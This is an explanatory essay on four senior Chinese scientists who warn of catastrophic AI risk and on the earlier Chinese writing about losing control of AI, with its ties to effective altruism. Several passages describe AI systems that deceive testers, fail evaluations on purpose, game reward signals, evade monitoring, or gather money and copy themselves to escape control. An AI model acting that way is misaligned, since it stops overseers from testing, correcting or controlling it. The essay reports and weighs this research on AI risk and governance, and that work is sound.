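# How Chinese scientists came to warn of catastrophic AI risk outside effective altruism networks

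## Who are these scientists, and what are effective altruism networks?

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a panel at the US Capitol on the danger that artificial intelligence (AI) poses to human survival. Two of the four speakers, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video from China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that they agreed with the two North American speakers that the best-known warnings of extinction are not overstated.

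Xue, Zeng, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are the leading figures in a small group of senior Chinese academics who, since 2023, have said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. In Britain and the United States, similar warnings grew largely out of two linked communities, effective altruism and rationalism, which supplied many of the arguments and much of the money and staff for work on the problem. Both communities barely existed in China.

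### The four scientists

Andrew Yao is the most decorated of them. He is a theorist whose curriculum vitae, Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, lists algorithms, cryptography, quantum computing and AI among his fields. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Tsinghua describes him as the first Chinese scientist to do so. He left Princeton in 2004 for Tsinghua, one of Beijing's two leading universities, where he now heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and, since April 2024, a new College of AI. He belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the US National Academy of Sciences. His former students founded the software company Megvii and the driverless-car company Pony.ai, and President Xi Jinping praised his teaching and research in 2024, as TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024) reported.

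Zhang Ya-Qin made his career in industry. He was an executive at Microsoft for 16 years, where he ran its Asian research laboratory for a time, and president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, from 2014 to 2019. He then became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. According to his profile there, Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, he has more than 500 papers and 60 US patents, mostly in digital video and AI, and sits on the boards of four public companies. He is a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Of the four scientists, he appears to have the most to lose if fear of AI slows the business.

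Xue Lan studies public policy rather than computer science, in particular science and innovation policy, crisis management and global governance. He is dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua. He also directs the national expert committee on AI governance, according to Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026). *Professor Lan Xue*, a University of Hong Kong biography, also lists him as a Counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Abroad, he advises the OECD on science and technology and is a non-resident fellow of the Brookings Institution in Washington, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Lan XUE* (2025).

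Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. He is founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on the same national governance committee as Xue. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) also lists expert roles at the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* gives a fuller list, which includes a Center for Long-term AI that he founded.

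All four have had ties to Xue's governance institute at Tsinghua. Yao chairs its academic committee, Tsinghua University lists Zhang as an academic member, and Carnegie Council's *Yi Zeng* lists Zeng as a chief scientist at the institute. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four unconnected scientists would be.

These scientists are also hard to label because they have ties to both universities and the state. After the Sanders panel, Fox News called Xue and Zeng "Chinese AI governance officials", while a Washington Post editorial called them "Chinese academics". Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* quotes both descriptions. "Academics" fits their main jobs better, but both men advise the government.

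### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and loss of control

People who warn about AI use several terms for what they fear, and often switch between them. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm to a whole society or worse, either because someone misuses AI or because an AI system escapes human control. The examples TIME associates with Yao fit this definition: future systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own or help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

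*Existential risk* is the gravest kind of catastrophic risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered epidemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. If people lived on in comfort but could never again decide their own future, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had died.

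*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. When Sanders asked Zeng how this might happen, Zeng said that it depends on whether people hand decisions to AI and whether they can still tell when and how to step in. The resulting harm could be large or small, so a scientist can worry about loss of control without predicting extinction. A scientist can also fear a catastrophe that doesn't involve loss of control, such as a terrorist attack using an AI system that works as the terrorists intend.

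### Effective altruism and rationalism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. It took shape around Oxford in about 2010, and its early members mostly wanted to know which charities did most for the world's poor. Some of them later reasoned that the future could hold far more people than are alive today, so preventing extinction might do more good than almost anything else. They saw advanced AI as one of the more likely causes of extinction, so the movement came to spend a large share of its effort on AI.

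Rationalism here refers to the online community around LessWrong, a forum that the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. Yudkowsky had already argued for years that a machine much more intelligent than its makers would probably pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Members worked out many of the arguments about AI risk on the forum, years before most machine-learning researchers took an interest. The rationalist and effective altruist communities overlap heavily, though many people belong to only one.

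In the West, these networks spread the arguments for AI safety through forums, blogs and books. They recruited mostly students, through university groups, conferences and reading courses of several weeks that they call fellowships. They also raised money. Their largest funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and it paid for safety research when few universities or governments would. The careers charity 80,000 Hours steered graduates towards jobs in research groups, government and the laboratories that build the most capable AI. A student could come across the arguments in a reading group at nineteen, study them on a grant and work on AI safety at a laboratory by twenty-five, with help from the same network throughout.

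Some Western scientists also came to worry about catastrophic AI risk outside effective altruism (EA) networks. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of today's AI, spent his career in universities and at Google. He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. A Chinese professor who reached the same worry without EA would be less unusual than a comparison with LessWrong alone suggests.

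### How small the network was in China

The movement's own surveys roughly show where its members live. In 2019, 1.4 per cent of respondents lived in China and India combined, the same share as in Sweden, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Geographic Distribution of EAs*. In *EA Survey 2024*, almost half of respondents still lived in the United States or Britain. The surveys may well miss people who read only Chinese, because respondents are volunteers who hear about them through the movement's mostly English-language channels, but they would have to miss a great many to change the overall distribution.

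The closest figure to a headcount of people working on AI safety in China is one person's guess. In 2023 a Chinese contributor to LessWrong estimated in *AI Safety in China* that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in the field, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists. The contributor estimated that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. The contributor also called EA "a toxic brand" in China and blamed the idea of altruism itself rather than anything particular to the movement. One commenter in the forum's wider discussion wrote that people respect working extra hard for an employer but see volunteering for a local charity as childish.

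These are one observer's impressions. The writer gave no sources, had worked only in smaller companies, and was hoping to enter the field. The estimate also concerns people with jobs in AI safety, so it could easily leave out professors who took up the subject when they already held a chair. All four scientists here held senior posts of that sort.

Several readers disagreed. One blamed the lack of activity almost entirely on the language barrier, and saw little reason why a Chinese audience should be less receptive once someone presented the arguments competently. Another made a milder version of the point about altruism, saying that most Chinese families remember being duped by people who professed high moral purposes, but would not object to generosity that makes no claim to status or authority. A reader who had left China in 2015 knew many young Chinese who cared about doing good, and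 mentioned giving a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat, with only positive comments. These responses are no better as evidence than the original post, but they show that people with first-hand knowledge of China disagreed about why EA had so little influence there.

The contributor was more hopeful about spreading concern over the danger itself, and claimed that AI safety seems less weird to people in China than to people in the West and that the government listens to recognised experts in a field. If so, concern could spread without the movement, as long as someone with enough standing took it up. One reader pointed out that some prominent people from China had just signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, and asked whether that changed the contributor's mind.

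The movement is small partly because its own members held back. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Benjamin Todd (2018) described himself as "very cautious" about translating EA material into Chinese or doing broad outreach in China. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had lived in China for almost a year and spoke basic Chinese. People on the forums argued that a first impression on a mass audience is hard to reverse, and that censorship makes a bad one riskier in China. Translation was also a problem, since one candidate term for "existential risk" differs by a single character from the Chinese title of a zombie video game. Wang, a Chinese reader living in the West, broadly agreed with Todd that the movement should begin with person-to-person contact with a few people who had key expertise.

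*Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a later forum post, still advised against broad outreach, though by then there were Chinese editions of two standard books on the subject, *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord. This policy also makes it harder to infer the movement's influence from its size, because quiet contact with a few experts would leave little trace in a survey or a list of local groups. Such an approach would aim at people like a Turing laureate or the head of a national committee.

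Local effective altruism groups existed, but they were small and lacked continuity. The city guide SmartShanghai listed one in *Effective Altruism Shanghai*, last updated in February 2024 with no upcoming events, though a student in Shanghai who looked for a group reported in *Looking for co-organizers to start an EA awareness group* that China had none. At New York University's Shanghai campus, an organiser started an eight-week reading course in 2022 and advertised it without using the movement's vocabulary. Nine of the twelve participants in its last term attended every meeting. The group had trouble getting approval from the committee that oversees student clubs, where its links to Oxford raised worries about foreign influence. The course stopped because of this and because its organisers kept moving abroad. Another project, listed on the funding site Manifund as *EA Community Building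 Initiative in China*, aimed to build a community of Chinese donors around a localised version of effective altruism. Its founders chose to stay anonymous.

### Three senses of "outside"

To say that the four scientists stand outside EA networks could mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

"Outside" could mean that the scientists are not *members*, in that they do not call themselves effective altruists or rationalists and did not come up through the groups, courses and jobs described above. It could mean that the networks did not *persuade* them, and that they reached their views in another way, such as through their own research or conversations with colleagues. Or it could mean that the networks did not *organise or pay for* the meetings they attended, the statements they signed or the institutes that invited them.

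A scientist can be outside effective altruism (EA) networks in one sense and inside them in another. Someone who has never heard of LessWrong may attend a conference that an EA foundation paid for. Someone else may find Yudkowsky's writing convincing but never meet another of his readers. Whether contact with EA ideas persuaded a scientist is the hardest thing to establish, because people seldom record what changed their minds. The best evidence is dated writing from before the contact. Invitations, host organisations and grant records can settle whether a scientist had organisational or financial ties to these networks.

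Limited evidence suggests that the four men are not members of effective altruism (EA) networks. Their profiles from Tsinghua, Fudan and the Singapore conference list no posts at EA organisations, but this is weak evidence because an official profile would be unlikely to mention a reading group. Their age and seniority are stronger evidence. The networks recruited mainly students and graduates who had yet to choose a career, whereas Yao won the Turing Award about a decade before the movement took shape, and Zhang and Xue already held senior posts by then. The name of Zeng's Center for Long-term AI recalls "longtermism", the view, common among effective altruists, that the distant future matters a great deal morally, but the similar name does not show that he is a member.

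## What had Chinese scientists written about losing control of AI before 2023?

From 2015, several Chinese academics asked in print whether people could keep control of very advanced AI. They wrote mainly for Chinese readers and often disagreed. Of the four scientists, only Zeng played a leading role in this early work.

Their usual term for a machine that can do everything a person can was *strong AI* (强人工智能). English-speaking researchers more often call this *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). A machine that outdoes people at everything is a *superintelligence*.

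### Super brains and the singularity, 2015 to 2017

In January 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, asked in the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* whether humans could build a "super brain". He later ran the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a blog post on three Chinese researchers, sets out his reasoning. Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to building a machine that copies the human brain closely enough to match it. He thought such a machine could then overtake people, because electronic parts outperform living tissue and the machine could run without rest, cooperate at any scale and repeatedly improve itself. He was more hopeful than afraid, and looked forward to humanity merging into something grander. But he admitted that people could meet either angels or devils,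 and that he might be too optimistic.

Similar ideas reached a much wider public a month later, when a Chinese translation of a long essay on superintelligence spread on the messaging app WeChat. The American blogger Tim Urban had just published the original. The translation presented the essay as the strongest case yet for the singularity, the supposed moment when machines surpass human intelligence and upend society.

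William Wang (2015), then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, called singularity theory junk science in *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory"), a column in the China Computer Federation's magazine. He objected that the theory had no mathematical formulation, testable measure or repeatable experiments behind it. He spent much of the column attacking the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the singularity and also, as Wang points out, sold longevity pills. Wang said people had no need at all to worry about their safety. He based this on what machines did badly in 2015, such as understanding strong accents and translating Chinese, which is weak evidence about later systems. Urban had also relied heavily on *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a standard text among effective altruists and rationalists. Wang never mentions Bostrom, whose arguments don't depend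 on Kurzweil's.

Other Western warnings arrived through magazines and lectures. In June 2016, after the program AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion, People's Tribune's *"强人工智能"将如何改变世界* ("How Will Strong AI Change the World") described Stuart Russell's proposal to turn human values into code, but argued that machines would not go out of control under existing conditions, except in the sense that aircraft, dams or nuclear power might. The physicist Stephen Hawking (2017) spoke by video to a technology conference in Beijing in April 2017. He said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and took questions from Chinese scientists and investors. ZDNet's *Stephen Hawking issues familiar warning to China against AI* quotes him as saying that AI could supersede humans, whose slow biological evolution would leave them unable to compete.

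The historian Yuval Noah Harari spoke in Beijing that July about the end of organic humans, and an engineer raised his prediction at a public forum in Shanghai run by the newspaper Wenhui Bao. One of the speakers, Yu Hai, answered that machines have intelligence but no consciousness, and that Harari's prediction fails unless they acquire it (Wenhui Bao, 2017). Yu thought nobody could yet tell whether engineers might one day make a machine conscious, but he trusted future people not to let their own creation destroy them. Bostrom, by contrast, argues that a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong goal is dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

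### Should anyone build it? 2018 to 2020

Chinese computer scientists were soon debating whether to build strong AI. In January 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote in the China Computer Federation's magazine that mainstream researchers did not treat strong AI as a goal, and that there were good reasons not to pursue it. Huang replied in the next issue that humanity could not remain satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence. Either could hold his position without believing that strong AI would be harmless.

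The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went further at around the same time. Jeff Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarised a long essay in which Zhao treated superintelligence as an existential risk and proposed three safeguards. People would need almost boundless energy, so that they would not have to compete with machines for it. Engineers would build a kind of bomb into each system, to destroy it if it tried to rewrite its own programming. Zhao thought technical measures would not be enough, so he also called for a new world political order based on *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an old Chinese idea that he had adapted.

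Ding drew the comparison with Bostrom, and it doesn't show that Zhao had borrowed from Bostrom. Ding was then a graduate student at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, and had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. Bostrom's circle is therefore unlikely to have cultivated Zhao, although Zhao could still have read Bostrom's book.

In August 2020, Wang Yanyu called on academics to create a specialist field for AI risk in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"). Wang, who worked on the history of science and technology strategy at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, named strong AI as the major risk of the future. He doubted that existing governance could contain it, because ethical constraints fail, companies do not regulate themselves reliably, terrorists can use technology too, and no area is off limits to innovation.

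### The Peking University article of 2021

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave the fullest treatment the next year. Seven researchers wrote it, and the last two listed were Huang and Gao Wen, another senior Peking University computer scientist. They wrote it for the Chinese Academy of Engineering's policy journal, as part of an AI strategy project the academy had commissioned, so their readers were engineers and people who advise the state. "Security" in the title translates *anquan* (安全), which covers both accidents and deliberate attacks.

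Liu and colleagues trace the danger to three sources:

- *Models that nobody can interpret.* If doctors cannot tell which factors led a system to a diagnosis, they can judge its reliability only from statistics. They also cannot rule out that something other than the intended goal influenced it.
- *Unreliable algorithms and hardware.* The examples are ordinary engineering failures: a European rocket lost because a number had more digits than its hardware could hold, and a stock-market crash in which automated trading relied on a false assumption.
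- *Autonomous consciousness that nobody can control.* People may control the first version of a system well. If it can then write the rules for its own development, each version may improve the next faster than people could, until it is far beyond their understanding.

The paper then proposes assessing a system's capability, motivation and behaviour. The key capability threshold is the point at which a computer can design intelligence without human help. On motivation, the paper warns that a system which obeys while it is weak may stop obeying once it surpasses people. This makes behaviour hard to judge, because a system able to plan around its supervisors could behave well in early tests and differently later, which would make good test results poor evidence of safety.

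For the research stage, they recommend better theory, so that people can understand models; strict limits on a system's basic values; and common technical standards for designs, training methods, data and safety guarantees. They would write explicit rules for what a system may do, monitor its actions and interrupt it when it breaks the rules. For the application stage, they recommend preventing human errors and misuse, choosing the system's motivations in advance and giving it human values. They also ask for international cooperation and more trained specialists. Their own warning about behaviour casts doubt on the monitoring proposal, since a system that can deceive its testers might also deceive whatever monitors it in use.

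Although this list sounds calm, the article ends by warning that, after an intelligence explosion, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Bostrom argued only that catastrophe was a plausible default. The authors also complain that Chinese researchers and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to making AGI safe, and say that China was behind other countries on AGI safety.

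It is hard to say how many people read the paper. The journal's website lists 5,784 visits and no citations, but such counters often miss citations elsewhere.

### What the article took from Bostrom

Thirteen of the 23 references are to works in Chinese, including Zhou and Huang's exchange and Huang's 2015 essay. On how to keep control, though, the article relies on one foreign book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which it cites five times. From it the article takes the "treacherous turn", when a system that has behaved well while weak acts against its makers. It also takes Bostrom's four ways of choosing a machine's motives: engineers could write down its rules or goals directly, limit its ambitions, start from a system whose motives are already acceptable, or specify a process by which it works out the right standards for itself.

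The article owes more to Bostrom than its citations show. Like Bostrom, it describes control as a problem between a principal and an agent, and it uses his example of a machine that is told to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles. Its closing call for a controlled intelligence explosion with the right starting conditions closely follows Bostrom's framing of his whole project.

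This also helps explain a passage that Logogram finds incoherent. The authors first call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values, then discuss reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and conclude that only a simulation of the whole human brain would work. This makes little sense as a research plan, but Bostrom's chapter on the subject covers the same methods in roughly the same order, and he applies the point about brain simulation only to copying the way humans acquire values. The authors seem to have compressed a list of separate options into a single argument.

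The other Western works matter much less to the article. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, supplies an image of computer abilities as a rising sea that covers a landscape of human skills. The article cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, only to show that American researchers were studying the problem. Logogram sees a rough match between the three sources of danger and earlier Western classifications, but any engineer who thought about unreliable software could easily come up with similar categories.

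Some of the article clearly reflects Huang's own research. He had long worked on computers that imitate the brain's nerve cells, and the article treats such a machine as a basic route to AGI. It also puts consciousness at the centre of the danger, as Yu Hai had done in Shanghai but Bostrom had not. Logogram makes the fair complaint that the article uses "consciousness" both for something useful that lets people learn efficiently and for whatever makes a machine escape control.

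### Zeng's survey

While that article was in press, Zeng was surveying other people's views on strong AI. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) was published in March 2023, but Zeng and Sun collected the responses between 18 May and 14 July 2021, well before ChatGPT. Their 13-question online survey, shared partly through WeChat, received 1,032 valid responses. About 29 per cent of respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27 per cent worked in other natural sciences, 5 per cent worked in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest had other occupations. Huang took part in the early discussions and helped to reach other organisations, so the survey and the Peking University article came from overlapping groups of people.

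| View of strong AI | All respondents | Respondents with academic honours |
|---|---|---|
| It poses a risk to human existence | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| People should develop it | 77.13% | 79.03% |

At least 45 per cent of respondents thought both that strong AI threatened human existence and that people should build it anyway, assuming everyone answered both questions. People outside AI were more likely to see an existential risk than people working in it. In the written answers, the most common worry was that strong AI would be uncontrollable. Around 69 per cent were optimistic about humans' part in living harmoniously with strong AI, and a similar share about the AI's part, though the report switches the two exact figures between passages.

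These results can't be taken to represent Chinese opinion, or even the opinion of Chinese scientists, because respondents chose to take part, and people already interested in strong AI are more likely to open a questionnaire about it. Only 63 respondents held the academic honours in the right-hand column. Respondents also judged only whether a risk exists, not how large it is, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could give the same answer as someone who put it at one in two.

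The figures on timing are weaker still. Zeng and Sun report that 89 per cent expected strong AI at some point, counting those who answered "after 2120", and conclude that Chinese experts expect it somewhat later than foreign ones. But because "after 2120" has no end date, the 89 per cent is roughly the share who thought strong AI would ever arrive. It isn't directly comparable to the date by which foreign experts thought strong AI 90 per cent likely. The survey does show that hundreds of educated Chinese respondents were willing to call strong AI an existential risk in 2021.

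### Imported, independent or both?

Yuan, writing at about the time of the survey, did not accept the premise. *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* argues from historical materialism, the Marxist theory of history, that AI's benefits and risks come from how people use it, which depends on how a society organises production. This account leaves little room for a machine with aims of its own.

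Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, had criticised neural networks for years as fragile and hard to explain. In a 2022 speech, which Logogram quotes, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that systems behave unpredictably, a much milder loss of control than the kind Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. Zhang also had a commercial reason to stress the problem, as chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Still, his argument grew out of his own technical criticisms and shows no obvious influence from Bostrom's book.

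*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) dates Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and describes the ideas as international ones that spread into China. That account fits the 2021 article well but Huang's first essay less well, since he was already writing about self-improving machines in January 2015. *Superintelligence* had come out six months earlier, though, so the date alone can't show that he reached the idea without it. Huang closed his essay with a line from Alan Turing, who had suggested in 1951 that machines might one day take control. Chinese and Western writers could both draw on that older tradition, so they may have shared the idea without one group getting it from the other.

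Chinese scientists probably took much of the argument about superintelligence from published work and combined it with concerns of their own. The Peking University group did not belong to the effective altruism movement, but they could learn the argument from a book popular in the movement, which any university library could buy. The only visible link between their article and the Western network is Brian Tse, who contributed to the English translation through which their ideas reached readers outside China. Tse founded the organisation now called Concordia AI and is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain.

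The early texts show that colleagues of Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue in Beijing were discussing loss of control in Chinese well before 2023, and that a national academy had paid for some of the work. They are only circumstantial evidence that this work influenced the three, because it is not known whether any of them had read it.

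## What have Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng said and signed?

Zeng published his survey on strong AI in March 2023. That month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Zeng signed it, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects quotations from Chinese officials and scientists. By October, Yao, Zhang and Xue had put their names to warnings too.

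The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that Yudkowsky co-founded, campaigns for governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It chose the memo's quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo is better evidence of what these men said than of how many people in China agree with them.

### Zeng: why would a superintelligence protect people?

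In July 2023 Zeng told a UN Security Council briefing on AI that the technology could cause human extinction in the short or long term. He argued that the long-term risk arose because people had not given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades.

In a 2023 remark quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), he also said that a superintelligence may see humans as humans see ants. He asked why it should treat people any better if they can't treat other kinds of life with kindness. He concluded that human behaviour is the biggest obstacle to living alongside AI.

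Bostrom's argument about wrong goals, by contrast, doesn't depend on how people treat animals. In the remark, Zeng seems to assume that a superintelligence would judge people by their conduct, or at least learn from it, but he doesn't explain why it would. The ants also illustrate indifference better than hostility, since people rarely set out to exterminate ants but destroy many nests when they build roads. Zeng used the ants again in a March 2024 interview and added that many people expect a superintelligence to compete with humans for resources. It's unclear whether he expects this himself.

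His point about timing is stronger. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade. If they succeed, and finding a reason for such a machine to protect people takes several decades, the machine will come first. Both figures are guesses, but his argument depends only on which comes first.

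Nearly three years later, on the Sanders panel, Zeng said that people had neither the scientific evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. (MIRI dates the panel 29 April 2026 and Xue's institute dates it 30 April. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of Washington in spring, so both could be right.) The lack of a method means that people who want to build a superintelligence still have to show it can be kept safe, though it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. Yao, Zhang and Xue had already endorsed a similar burden of proof for developers of the most capable systems.

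### Yao: models that deceive

Yao gave his most specific warning in June 2025, when he said that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough, and called for attention to existential risks. The South China Morning Post reported the remark, which MIRI quotes.

A model that deceives its testers makes its own test results unreliable, as the Peking University group had warned in 2021. Suppose a laboratory's staff want to know whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, so they ask it to try in a sealed-off copy of the grid's software. A model that recognises the test and has some reason to look harmless could fail on purpose. The staff would then release it, believing it lacked the skill.

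More evidence is available now than in 2021, when there was little to observe. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This supports the first part of Yao's warning, but it falls well short of showing that any model is hiding a plan to escape human control.

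Yao's background in cryptography may help explain why he chose this danger. Cryptographers routinely ask what a dishonest participant could get away with. Someone trained to think that way might well distrust a machine's good behaviour, but this is a guess about his motives.

### The argument in *Science*

The fullest account of the danger that Yao has co-authored is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which Zhang and Xue also co-authored. It describes how companies could irreversibly lose control of AI systems and what governments should do to prevent it. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper's 25 authors, who include a fourth from China, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, call it a consensus paper. It shows what Yao, Zhang and Xue were willing to endorse, but not which parts any of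 them contributed.

The paper argues that there is no fundamental reason for AI to stop improving at human level, and that people should take seriously the possibility that systems will outperform humans in many critical fields within this decade or the next. Companies are also trying to make AI autonomous, so that it pursues goals and acts in the world without step-by-step instructions.

Someone could deliberately give an autonomous system a harmful goal, or the system could develop one by accident. Developers train AI with a reward signal, a score meant to measure success, but the score usually captures only part of what they want. A system can then learn to pursue the score instead. Training also can't cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue a different goal in a new situation.

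The paper then questions whether people could stop such a system. It could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms already do. Since AI now writes much of the world's software, it could also plant security flaws and exploit them later.

Their other route to disaster requires no plotting by AI. AI systems may become faster and cheaper than human workers, and a company or army that insists on checking AI decisions may fall behind one that doesn't. Each organisation could give up a little oversight for sensible reasons until people no longer controlled much that mattered. The authors warn that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". Zeng, who isn't an author, made a related point to Sanders about handing decisions to AI.

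Almost every step in this argument contains a "may" or a "could", and the authors give no probability for the whole. They argue instead that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early. A reader who thinks the chance of disaster is minute could reject that comparison, especially since some of their proposals would be expensive:

- Major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The authors estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety.
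- Developers of the most capable systems should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They would do this with a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence and claims that somebody could prove false, of the kind that aircraft makers already use.
- Outside auditors should have on-site access to these systems from the start of development, including their inner workings.
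- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.

Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain levels of capability, and would relax if progress slowed. This lets people who disagree about how fast AI will advance support the same policy. But the policy depends on measuring capability, and the authors admit that present tests can't reliably rule out dangerous abilities.

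### Zhang: the nuclear comparison

Zhang compared AI to nuclear technology in 2023. Wasil and Durgin quote him as saying that every technology is like nuclear technology, and that if humanity had a choice, it might be best never to discover dangerous materials such as uranium and radium.

The remark is striking from a former president of Baidu, but it isn't a call to give up AI. After uranium was discovered, governments built reactors as well as bombs and set up inspectors to watch both, so the remark can be read as a case for regulation. Two months after the pause letter, Zhang signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war, and the *Science* paper gives nuclear energy as an example of government oversight that works.

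The comparison is only partly accurate. Enriching uranium takes large plants that are difficult to hide, whereas someone who steals a finished AI model can copy it like any other file. Bengio and colleagues also note that AI, unlike uranium, can act, develop ideas and behave like an adversary. Training the largest models does resemble enrichment in that it takes supercomputers that governments could monitor, and Bengio and colleagues ask regulators to do so.

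The *Science* paper is also the most detailed set of proposals that Zhang has endorsed. The licences and outside audits it proposes would burden companies like Baidu, which he used to run, and so would the safety spending if they agreed to it. His support is therefore more telling than that of a professor who has never worked in industry, though he had already left Baidu and would not have had to pay for the measures himself.

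### Xue: cooperation and "safe zones"

Xue talks much more about why governments are badly placed to prevent an AI catastrophe than about how AI might cause one. On the Sanders panel, he said there were many regional and bilateral agreements on AI, but they were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

His own institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, published an account of the event, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). It reports that the speakers wanted AI governance to count as a global public good and drew parallels with nuclear arms control in the Cold War. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it. A country that spent heavily on preventing loss of control of AI would protect its rivals too. Every country therefore has some reason to leave the expense to others, and the usual remedy is formal cooperation.

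The United States and China are also competing to build the best AI, which makes each wary of helping the other. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which their researchers could collaborate while the competition continued elsewhere. They would develop safety technology, recognise each other's standards, agree on technical protocols that let systems work together, and share ways of monitoring risk. He argued that the real contest is to build the most capable and safest systems, not between countries.

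The boundary of such a zone would be hard to draw. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful to a company or an army. Shared monitoring looks easier, because each side could warn the other about a dangerous behaviour without explaining how it built the model. Xue also wanted the two countries to help developing countries, so that AI doesn't widen the gap between rich and poor.

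Xue's account of regulation in China is in tension with the *Science* paper. He described a "learning-by-doing" approach in which China began with broad principles, moved to basic regulations and then wrote more targeted rules as the technology developed. He also favoured cooperation between government and industry over adversarial oversight. Learning by doing works well when a government can correct its mistakes. In the paper, Bengio, Xue and their colleagues argue that society must prepare for the largest risks well before they materialise, and that outsiders should inspect companies closely from the start.

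Requirements that tighten as AI reaches set levels of capability might reconcile the two positions, since a government could keep adapting its rules and still act before a disaster. But Xue appears the most comfortable of the four with gradual regulation.

### What each signature commits a person to

Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng have each signed or co-written at least two of the five best-known public texts on catastrophic AI risk. The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the only one with all their names.

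| Text | What it asks for | Yao | Zhang | Xue | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Signed |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Not reported | Signed | Not reported | Signed |
| *Science* paper, May 2024 | A third of AI research budgets for safety, and governments ready to halt dangerous development | Author | Author | Author | Not an author |
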